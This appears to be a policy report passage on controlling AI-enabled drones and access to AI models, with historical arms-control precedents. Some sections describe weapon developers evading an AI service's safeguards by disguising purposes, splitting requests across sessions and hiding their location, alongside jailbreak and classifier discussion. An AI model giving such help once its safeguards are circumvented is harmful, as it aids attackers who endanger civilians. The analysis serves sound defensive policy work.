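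Serial numbers are cheap, and most electronics already have them, but they help only if sellers record them. Manufacturers typically know their distributors but not the people those distributors sell to. A regime could require distributors to log the serial numbers in every bulk sale and answer trace requests within days. When a module turned up in wreckage, investigators could then find its last recorded buyer and look for other sales to the same person. Tracing would come too late to prevent the first attack, but it could stop the next purchase and make distributors fear being named in an investigation. It works badly for second-hand goods, and some markings do not survive an explosion.

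Manufacturers could also require online activation, so that a module works only after its owner registers it, and refuse to activate modules they knew to be stolen. Farmers and rescue teams who work without an internet connection would need an exception. Encryption would stop an armed group from copying the software out of a crashed drone, but it would also keep investigators out unless the manufacturer held a key and agreed to help. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's maps and targeting code because nobody had encrypted them.

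Sanctions do more to raise the risk for intermediaries than to block any one shipment. A government can sanction a trading company only after discovering it, and most of the sellers in Yle's records had made a single recorded sale by then. Intermediaries can evade sanctions on a company by registering a new one, but it is harder to escape criminal charges against individuals that way. The chief executive of Luminor, a Finnish company that supplied Nvidia chips to Mayak at least once, is charged with violating sanctions. RBC-Ukraine also reports that when smuggled data-centre chips ran short in China, intermediaries tried to order from an independent American company, which refused because it feared prosecution. Such fear deters businesses in countries with functioning courts, but has much less effect on a trader in a town that a militia controls.

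Manufacturers are under some pressure too. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Congress to act after the Zaporizhzhia reports, according to IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026). Nvidia has said it will cut off any Jetson distributor it finds violating American export controls. That promise covers distributors who break the law, but the Indian servers reached Russia through sales that were legal where they took place. A common control list would close such gaps among its members by making the same sale illegal in each of them.

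Interdiction, the seizure of goods in transit, works best on bulky cargo. In July 2025, US Central Command announced that Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis had intercepted more than 750 tons of Iranian weapons and equipment, including missiles and drone engines. A cargo that size needs a ship, a crew and a port, any of which an intelligence service can notice. Two thousand autonomy modules would fit in a van, so customs officers would need a tip to find them. The tip would most likely come from the records that the earlier steps produce: a refused licence, an unusual bulk order or a serial number from a previous attack.

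## How software and access to AI models could be restricted

The software in an autonomy module can be exported separately from the hardware. If a developer emails it to a customer abroad, customs officers have no shipment to inspect, but the customer receives the part that turns an ordinary drone into an AI-enabled weapon. This is an intangible transfer, an export of software, data or know-how by download, email, remote access or teaching, without any physical item crossing a border.

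American and European law already requires licences for many intangible transfers, but officials rarely see them and depend largely on exporters' own records. Prosecutions are possible when the restriction is clear. In 2008 an American jury convicted J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, of illegally sharing technical data from a US Air Force drone project with two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian. Roth was working under a military contract, unlike a hobbyist who posts tracking code online and may never learn who downloaded it.

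Copying also defeats limits on quantity. If a company loses 50 autonomy modules, they can equip only 50 drones, but if it loses one copy of the software, every group that can buy a suitable board can use it. No government can recall the file afterwards. The supplier keeps a little influence through updates, because software trained for one battlefield becomes less useful when the enemy changes its camouflage or jamming. Withholding updates does little to protect civilians, though, because they don't use camouflage or jamming.

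### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. American companies could sell it freely at home but needed a licence to export it, so many made a weaker version to sell abroad. The export versions of web browsers used 40-bit keys, while the domestic versions used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 computers.

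US export controls did not keep strong encryption away from people abroad who wanted it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared in other countries. The federal government investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the government relaxed the controls and let companies export most retail encryption after a technical review.

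The policy left ordinary users at risk for much longer. Many web servers kept supporting the weak export keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them. The controls probably did delay strong encryption in mass-market products, which intelligence agencies valued, but the delay affected people who accepted the default settings more than people with something to hide.

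The controls also faced a constitutional challenge in the United States. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government, and in 1999 a three-judge appeals panel ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme restrained it unlawfully. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again. The same uncertainty now applies to the trained parameters, or weights, of AI models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. American courts have expected licensing of speech to come with quick decisions and prompt access to a judge, so an export office that took six months to review each model would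 be vulnerable to legal challenge.

Drone-tracking code is hard to restrict for much the same reasons encryption was in the 1990s. A competent programmer can write it, companies in many countries sell it for civilian purposes, and a government that restricts its own exporters mostly helps their foreign competitors. The largest AI models differ from encryption software in that nobody can reproduce one by retyping code from a book, so controls on them could work until the first copy leaks.

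### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members tried to control hacking tools in 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, and then either extract data or make a program follow outside instructions. The controls covered the systems that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. The drafters left out the intrusion software itself because they knew that researchers routinely handle malicious code.

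That was still too broad. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to write a working attack to prove it is real, and explaining the attack to a manufacturer abroad transfers technology for developing intrusion software. When the United States published draft rules in May 2015, security companies objected that they might need licences to report flaws, or even to discuss them with foreign colleagues in the same firm. Legal uncertainty led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw that year from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where entrants disclose the flaws they find so that manufacturers can fix them.

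The American government dropped the draft and reopened negotiations with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also reworded the software entry to focus on tools that generate, deliver or remotely command intrusion software. American rules based on the entry took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with an exception that allows most exports without a licence. AI models improve in months, so correcting the same mistake in an AI regime would take several generations of models.

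The entry gave governments some power over spyware companies. Italy revoked the broad export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company, in 2016. But a hacker had already published the company's internal files in July 2015, and criminals began using some of the software flaws described in them within days. Export licensing restricts whom a company can sell to but doesn't make its servers more secure. An AI regime would therefore need security rules for developers as well as export licences, and it should exempt defensive work from the start.

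### American rules on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to the weights of some AI models. It created a control-list entry, 4E091, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for most destinations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Models with published weights were exempt, as were unpublished models less powerful than the best published one.

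The exemption for published weights was understandable, since a licence cannot stop the spread of a file that is already public, but it would have narrowed the control whenever an open model improved. It also rewarded companies for publishing their weights, because only those that kept them private needed a licence.

The rule also divided the world into tiers for access to AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The announcement came two days before most of the requirements were due to apply. The entry for model weights remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new regulation removed it. Because the rule was never really tried, nobody can say from experience whether a control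 on weights alone would have worked.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which nobody outside the company could download. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

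Anthropic says that every model it tested could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, attackers could have gotten elsewhere anything the order denied them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also worked with the government to strengthen the safeguard. Nationality is also a poor test for a regime concerned with terrorism, because the order as written would have cut off a Canadian hospital but not an American bomb-maker.

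The order's legal basis was also doubtful, and lifting the order did not resolve the question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. A Fable user sees answers but never the weights or the source code, and the Commerce Department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that users can train a copycat model on the answers (distillation). The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the same rules do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a release, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

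The November 2026 regulation removed model weights from the control list but added controls on renting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said these were meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chip shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. An Nvidia H100 rates at roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. A regime against non-state actors would have to cover much smaller customers.

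At the end of 2026, the United States controls advanced chips and some remote use of them, but its control list has no entry for the weights of trained models. It can still require an individual company to get a licence by writing to it, as it did in June.

### Safeguards on hosted models

Most control over dangerous uses of the leading American models now comes from their developers, which keep the weights on their own servers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

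A developer can start by checking who its customers are. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic can ask consumers for an identity document and a photo or video of their face, but the revised policy does not apply to business customers. Even a perfect identity check at sign-up would not stop someone from using a stolen account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

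Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, and Anthropic adds classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read the conversation and block it if it looks harmful. Harmful and innocent requests overlap, so the company sets the classifiers to block some that are probably innocent. This margin helps against "jailbreaks", the tricks users use to get around safeguards, because a minor trick may unlock only material that was harmless anyway. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but which also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks and expects that someone will eventually find a universal one.

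AI companies can monitor use of their models to detect misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study jailbreaks. It also describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look for Chinese and Hong Kong intermediaries and to draft enquiries that concealed the final customer. Each request looked like routine office work, and only the whole pattern suggested that the goods were for Russia's government and defence industry. Anthropic had seen the planning, which a licensing officer reviewing one application from the scheme would not see.

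When investigators conclude that a customer is breaking the rules, they close the account. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Some of these accounts may have belonged to the same person, since one person can hold several accounts and open another after a ban.

### The drone and rocket developers

Anthropic's September 2026 report is the best evidence of how these safeguards perform against weapon makers. In mid-May 2026, a small team in Russia began using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed the software to choose targets, including people, and to trigger the explosive without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. Anthropic judged that the team were freelancers and not part of the Russian state. They claimed to have state funding, but Anthropic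 could not verify this. If they had delivered a working weapon, it would probably have gone to an army.

Anthropic does not offer its service in Russia, but the team hid its location by routing traffic through rented servers. Investigators linked the team to nine accounts, eight of which it had used only for ordinary freelance work. Such a mixture makes early detection difficult, because a customer with months of innocent programming looks like any other small software firm. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it is unclear from the company's report how much usable code the team had already saved in its own files.

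A group in northern Yemen, most of which the Houthis control, used several copies of Claude in place of a team of engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, because the group disguised its purpose and divided the work among separate sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that it could run offline. Banned users keep whatever the model has already produced for them.

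The cases show that AI can replace some of the engineers whose scarcity has held armed groups back, but not that it can turn beginners into weapon designers, because both groups already had hardware and expertise. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models were much worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier. Anthropic has since added classifiers aimed at weapons development and high-yield explosives. All of this is Anthropic's own account, which covers only the misuse it noticed.

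### Release to vetted users

If refusals are unreliable, a developer can withhold the model from the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

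Anthropic gave the model to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had widened access to more than 200 companies and governments by early June, and that organisations had spent two months lobbying to be included. OpenAI was vetting security researchers in a similar way.

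The full restriction lasted about nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The delay gave the partners time to fix the worst flaws, and gave Anthropic time to double its safeguards staff in the last month. Even so, some hospitals or water companies might not install the repairs.

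By October Anthropic had turned vetted access into something close to a private licensing system. Its guide to the *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. Individual researchers can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work, and must show a government identity document. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, apply as organisations and must provide evidence of their business. The highest tier is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank payments, and is normally limited to 25 users per organisation. All three tiers prohibit extortion and physical damage, and the two higher tiers require background checks. Customers in every tier must also replace their access keys at least every seven days, which would have shortened the three-week theft.

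These checks are more thorough than most exporters could afford for a $90 module, and Anthropic can monitor what customers do after approval. But Anthropic, a private company, is deciding which foreign banks and power companies get the best defensive tools, and it reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. Other countries may not accept this arrangement for long. An international regime could at least publish common criteria and give rejected applicants a way to appeal.

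### Open-weight models

None of these restrictions work once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can then run the model privately and retrain it to remove its refusals. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the leading models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The institute warned that open models' growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

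Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing cyberattack data reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

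The likely reason is that attacking software takes much the same skill as repairing it. A model that learns to trace how a program fails has learned most of what it needs to exploit the failure, even if nobody shows it an attack. The filtering may also have come too late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Filtering at that stage cannot remove what the base model had already learned. Moonshot's result doesn't test filtering from the beginning, which might work better, especially in biology and chemistry, where an attacker depends more on specialised facts that most users would not miss.

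Still, the filter raised the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, and Moonshot accepted the worse score though no treaty required it. Someone with the published weights could try to train the missing material back in. That would take far less computing power than training a new model, but for a model of this size it would probably still take more than a five-person cell has.

The size of large AI models gives some protection for now, because most groups would have to rent the hardware to run them, and a cloud company can ask who they are. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Stored at four bits per parameter, its weights alone would take up about 1.5 terabytes, or the memory of 11 Nvidia H200 chips. But 11 chips is a very small order by cloud standards, and Puri found that the model size needed for a given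 score fell about tenfold in a year, which suggests that the protection won't last.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Besides regulating the upload, a government could ask large hosting websites to remove a model that fails a safety test, and ask cloud companies to refuse to run it. Determined users would find copies elsewhere, but impulsive or unskilled attackers, whom an easily available model helps most, might not bother.

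### The case for publishing weights

The June 2026 shutdown is a good argument for open models. Customers everywhere lost access to two products for nearly three weeks because one government sent an order to one company. A government or hospital in a poorer country that relies on a hosted model always runs that risk. It also pays foreign prices and sends its data abroad. With a downloaded model, it can keep the model whatever the US or Chinese government decides, and adapt it to local languages without asking permission.

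Defenders also benefit from having a model's weights. A small security team can examine confidential code with a model on its own machines, without having to persuade a foreign company that it deserves access. It also avoids false alarms from the classifiers on hosted models, which are most likely to interrupt people doing legitimate security work. Some safety research also requires the weights, because outside researchers who can only send requests to a model cannot inspect how it produces its answers or thoroughly test whether someone could remove its safeguards.

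These benefits are large for most open models, few of which would substantially help a terrorist. The case for limits concerns the few models near the frontier, and rests on publication being irreversible. A company that discovers a dangerous skill in a hosted model can add a classifier that week, but it cannot recall or fix copies of a published model that others have already downloaded. Publication also helps attackers sooner than defenders, because a criminal can use a new flaw the same day, while a hospital may take months to install the repair.

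Delaying the release of a model's weights would preserve more of the benefits than banning it. Developers could give a new model to vetted defenders first and publish the weights later, once the most serious software flaws had been fixed and tests showed little additional danger. Poorer countries would get the model some months late, unless the regime gave their public institutions early access. A delay helps less with biology, because strengthening people's immunity takes longer than fixing software, so the regime might have to restrict models' biological skills for longer.

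### What coordination would add

Companies already do much of this voluntarily, but each sets its own standard and can change it when a competitor gains ground. Governments could start by agreeing on common pre-release tests, with capability thresholds like those Gupta and Reddie propose. Anthropic has promised to give the US government early access to models that advance national-security capabilities and to work towards a shared, voluntary industry standard. It is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, a jailbreak's severity depends on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale might have prevented the June dispute, in which a government and a company disagreed about whether a finding justified shutting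 down a product.

Other countries will accept test results only if they can see them, but American policy may be becoming less open. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, officials reportedly told the US government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations of models. Publishing every detail would show attackers which model to choose, so the regime would need a confidential channel through which each member's testers could repeat the others' work.

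Members could also share warnings about banned users. When Anthropic found weapon makers working on several platforms, it passed its findings to the other companies, but it chose whom to tell. A regime could make such warnings routine, much as Wassenaar members notify each other of refused exports. Because users can give false names, a warning would need to describe the behaviour and include technical details such as payment information and network addresses. Warnings would also need to expire and be open to appeal, because otherwise a chemistry student wrongly flagged by one classifier could lose access to every major model. Privacy laws would limit what companies could send abroad.

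Finally, coordination could stop attackers from moving to a less careful provider. If nine companies refuse a request and a tenth with an equally good model accepts it, the nine refusals do little more than delay the attacker briefly. The regime would only need to supervise companies whose models could give substantial help, along with the websites and cloud companies that distribute those models. Some of these companies are Chinese, so an agreement between only the US and Europe would leave a large gap. This is one reason for the US-China talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors.

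Skilled users can already switch to another AI model easily. Anthropic banned one user, whom it linked to Chinese military research, for example, who was building software to plan attacks on air defences. The user had connected the software to a second model on a private network, and could have continued the work without Claude, though with a weaker assistant.

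## What earlier control regimes did to attacks by non-state groups

When a control blocks an attacker's first choice, the attacker may give up or switch to another weapon, supplier or target. Economists call this kind of switching "substitution". The value of a control regime depends on how often attackers switch and how much less harm their second choice does.

There is limited evidence of how earlier control regimes affected attacks by non-state groups, because researchers usually judge a regime by whether states obeyed it. For example, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security arrangements for lessons about AI, and all its cases of non-compliance involve governments. For most weapons, the only evidence about armed groups is a count of attacks before and after the rules changed. That comparison can't separate the effect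 of the rules from the effect of other events, such as a war ending in the same year.

### Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles

The closest parallel to an AI-guided drone is the shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. One person can carry it, most types steer themselves towards an aircraft's heat after launch, and newer types take less training to use. Factories have made about a million since the 1960s, and SIPRI estimated in the 2000s that between 500,000 and 750,000 still existed.

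Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on export rules for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles in 2000, but most governments paid little attention until November 2002, when attackers in Kenya fired two at an Israeli airliner and narrowly missed. The arms researcher Matt Schroeder counts five multilateral agreements on exports after that attack. Stricter Wassenaar rules in 2003 told members to sell only to governments and to consider how well the buyer would guard its stock. Governments also paid to destroy surplus missiles. By 2011 the United States and others had destroyed more than 32,500 in over 30 countries, according to AIN (2011), an aviation news service. The American programme's total later passed 41,000.

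The fullest record of attacks is RAND's *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation*, by Zeigler, Hou and colleagues. It counts 65 attacks on civil aircraft, which killed more than 1,000 people. There were 8 in the 1970s, 21 in the 1980s, 29 in the 1990s and 7 in the 2000s. The count runs to the end of 2018, but the last attack was in 2007. Other totals are lower, partly because RAND includes misses and three plots that failed before launch. AIN reports a State Department figure of more than 40 aircraft hit and about 28 crashes since 1975, and Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance* gives more than 50 attacks.

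States tightened the rules after 2002 and the attacks stopped after 2007, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't show that the rules stopped them, because the wars in which groups fired most of the missiles ended at about the same time. The Angolan rebel movement UNITA carried out 22 of the 65 attacks, and its war ended in 2002, the year of the attack in Kenya. Another seven attacks took place in Afghanistan, and five in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, all within three months in 1993. Of the 29 attacks in the 1990s, 21 took place in unfinished Cold War conflicts or in wars that followed the Soviet collapse. Zeigler and colleagues also find that most groups obtained their missiles from foreign patrons. The United States armed UNITA and the Afghan rebels, and stopped because its policy changed.

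The wars that began in 2011 are a better test. Libya had roughly 21,000 of the missiles and Syria more than 17,000, and looters emptied many of the depots. According to the Arms Control Association, smugglers may have carried some Libyan missiles to insurgents in Mali. This time, the United States refused to give such missiles to Syrian rebels and pressed its Gulf allies not to supply them either, largely because it feared attacks on airliners. RAND recorded no attacks on civil aircraft with these missiles from 2011 to 2018.

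That restraint may be partly due to the norm the agreements created. It can't be the whole explanation, because Zeigler and colleagues list 57 armed groups that had the missiles or probably did, and some chose to fire them at military aircraft instead. Airlines had also learned to avoid war zones, and the missiles are effective only up to about 15,000 feet, well below jets' cruising altitude. Jets are also harder to bring down. Attackers destroyed 34 of the 41 propeller aircraft they targeted but only 7 of 17 jets.

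Islamic State's branch in Sinai had a choice of weapons. It shot down an Egyptian military helicopter with a missile in January 2014, and in October 2015 it destroyed a Russian airliner with a bomb smuggled on board, killing 224 people. Even perfect control of missiles would not have prevented the airliner bombing. The quiet period may also be over. In October 2024 Sudan's Rapid Support Forces shot down a cargo plane over Darfur, though it is unclear what weapon they used and whom the flight was supplying.

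The controls probably limited groups' access to the best missiles more than their access to missiles in general. In most of the attacks where investigators know the model, the group used a first-generation design from the 1960s, which flares can easily decoy. This is partly because many of the attacks took place before newer models were common.

### Chemical weapons

The Australia Group has coordinated export controls on ingredients for chemical weapons since 1985. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, forbids its members to make or keep these weapons and requires them to make private production a crime.

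The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. Japan was a founding member of the Australia Group, but the group's rules covered only exports, and Aum bought its chemicals inside Japan through companies it controlled. A regime that controls only cross-border transfers of AI-enabled weapons has the same gap if a drone manufacturer and an attacker are in the same country.

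No armed group has carried out a nerve-agent attack on the scale of Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway since then. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, but only one group had carried out such an attack before it, so the lack of later attacks is weak evidence that the convention worked. Other factors may also explain it. Japan outlawed sarin within weeks of the attack, the police broke up the cult, and Aum had struggled to make pure sarin.

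Attacks with cruder chemicals became more common after the convention took effect. Insurgents in Iraq attached chlorine to truck bombs in 2006 and 2007. Islamic State later used chlorine and home-made sulphur mustard in Iraq and Syria, and the research company IHS Markit had recorded 71 alleged attacks by June 2017. Many of these remain unproven, but UN and convention investigators attributed two mustard attacks in Syria to Islamic State. Neither the convention's schedules nor the Australia Group's list includes chlorine, because cities need it to clean drinking water. The mustard attacks were a more serious failure for the regime, because states do control some of the ingredients. Islamic State had captured Mosul's laboratories and industrial stores, so it could manage without imports. Its chemical attacks dwindled as it lost the city in 2017. They had killed far fewer people than its bombs.

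The best argument for the Chemical Weapons Convention is that it left Islamic State with far fewer chemical weapons to capture in Syria. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, and by June 2014 ships had removed its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Islamic State was overrunning large parts of Syria and Iraq that same summer. However, Syria had concealed part of its programme, and its government went on using chemical weapons. No one can estimate how many attacks the removal prevented.

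### Explosives ingredients in the European Union

The EU's rules on explosives ingredients are the nearest precedent for restricting things that ordinary people buy. A regulation adopted in January 2013 and applied from September 2014 stopped the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, though each country could allow sales under a licence or, for some chemicals, a register of buyers. Shops had to report suspicious purchases. A second regulation, adopted in 2019 and applied from February 2021, abolished the register option and restricted more chemicals. It also explicitly extended the duties to online marketplaces and gave sellers 24 hours to report a suspicious purchase.

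Some of Europe's worst attacks with home-made explosives came after the first regulation. The attackers in Paris in November 2015 wore explosive vests, although most of their 130 victims died from gunfire. Bombers killed 32 people in Brussels in March 2016 and 22 in Manchester in May 2017. Enforcement had started slowly. Belgium did not pass its implementing law until four months after the Brussels bombings. In 2018 the European Commission proposed the stricter rules because it judged the existing ones inadequate.

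No bombing on that scale has hit the EU since 2021. This is again a before-and-after comparison, and Islamic State's decline could also explain the change. The group organised the Paris and Brussels attacks, and it lost the last of its territory in 2019. Many attackers had also stopped using bombs before the stricter rules applied. A man driving a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in July 2016, more than died in the Brussels and Manchester bombings together.

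Events in Catalonia in August 2017 come close to a natural experiment in how a group reacts to losing its explosives. A cell was preparing large bombs when its workshop blew up. Within a day, the surviving members drove a van into a crowd in Barcelona and attacked people in a nearby resort with a car and knives. Sixteen people died. The cell attacked sooner than planned and probably with less effect than the bombs would have had. It lost its explosives to an accident rather than a regulation, but a successful control might provoke a similar reaction.

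The duty to report may matter more than the refusal to sell. In April 2015 a German shop reported to the police a customer who had bought a large amount of a listed chemical under a false name. Officers then found a pipe bomb in his home. A court convicted him of weapons and explosives offences but could not establish that he had planned a terrorist attack, so even this case may not count as a prevented attack.

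### Landmines

More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. Since the Mine Ban Treaty took effect in March 1999, legal trade in them has almost ceased, and only about a dozen countries still make them or reserve the right to. Landmine Monitor, the research project that tracks the treaty, recorded about 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013.

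Casualties then rose again, to more than 8,600 in 2016. Improvised mines caused 3,789 of the 6,897 casualties recorded in 2018, and armed groups had laid most of those mines. Groups in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and elsewhere built them in workshops from locally available materials.

These figures count victims rather than attacks, and some of the victims stepped on factory-made mines that armies had laid decades earlier. The wars of the 2010s also distort the before-and-after comparison, because they would have raised casualties under any treaty. The ban probably did not cause the switch to improvised mines, since many groups were already making them when factory mines were still easy to find. The figures do indicate that a ban on factory production offers little protection against a weapon that workshops can make almost as well.

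Some armed groups stopped using anti-personnel mines voluntarily. More than 50 have signed a pledge against them organised by Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that negotiates with armed groups. Most of them wanted international recognition or depended on the people the mines would have injured, and neither reason applies to a cell that plans to attack strangers.

### Iranian missiles and drones in Yemen

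The Missile Technology Control Regime was almost three decades old when the Houthis began firing ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia in 2015. They started with missiles taken from the Yemeni army and then received help from Iran, which isn't a member of the regime. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on the Houthis in April 2015, and in January 2018 its experts found that Iran had failed to prevent the supply of missiles to the group.

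According to the Saudi-led coalition, a party to the war, the Houthis had fired 430 ballistic missiles and 851 drones at Saudi Arabia by December 2021, killing 59 civilians. The attacks on Saudi Arabia largely stopped with a truce in April 2022. Between November 2023 and July 2025, the Houthis attacked more than 100 merchant ships and sank four. The attacks rose and fell with political events, while the missile regime and the embargo changed little over those years.

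The regime probably had some effect on armed groups. The only groups publicly known to have used long-range ballistic missiles had a state behind them or had captured an army's stock. Private dealers don't sell these missiles, and no group has developed one alone. The difficulty of rocket engineering explains much of this, and the members' refusal to export probably explains some of the rest.

Drones have spread more freely to non-state groups. UN experts found that the Houthis' long-range drones contained engines and electronics from ordinary commercial suppliers in Europe and Asia. A sponsor can therefore send a group designs and a few critical parts, and the group can buy the rest.

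### Metal detectors and the displacement of attacks

The most careful research on substitution between types of attack concerns airport metal detectors, though these aren't an arms control regime. They made one type of attack harder from a known date, and researchers had long series of data on other types.

The Aviation Safety Network recorded 86 hijacking incidents in 1969 and 78 in 1970, according to Recommend's *In 2023 Airline Hijackings Are More Fiction Than Fact* (2023). American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, and Time's *American Notes Eureka Something Works* reported that nobody had hijacked a domestic airliner in the first five months. Major airports abroad installed detectors over the rest of the year. Worldwide, at least ten hijackings a year continued until 2002.

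In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined how policies against one type of attack affected the others. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988, separated by type. Their vector autoregression predicts each type of attack from recent counts of all the types, with a variable for each of six policies marking when it was in force. They could therefore estimate any fall in hijackings after airports introduced metal detectors, and any rise in kidnappings, while allowing for earlier trends.

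The study found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers hold hostages inside a building. Fortified embassies suffered fewer barricade missions in the long run, but assassinations increased. American laws passed in 1984 and the bombing of Libya in 1986 had no noticeable lasting effect. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* reports that Enders found that kidnappings and other hostage-taking replaced hijackings roughly one for one.

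A later study by the same economists puts a number on deadly attacks. Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, report this equation, shown here without its other policy variables:

y(t) = 4.04 + 0.406 × y(t−1) + 5.62 × METAL(t) + …

y(t) is the number of incidents in a quarter that killed at least one person, and METAL is 0 before the detectors and 1 afterwards. The detectors were associated with 5.62 more fatal incidents a quarter. Because about 41% of any change carries over into the next quarter, the long-run increase is 5.62 ÷ (1 − 0.406), or 9.46 incidents a quarter.

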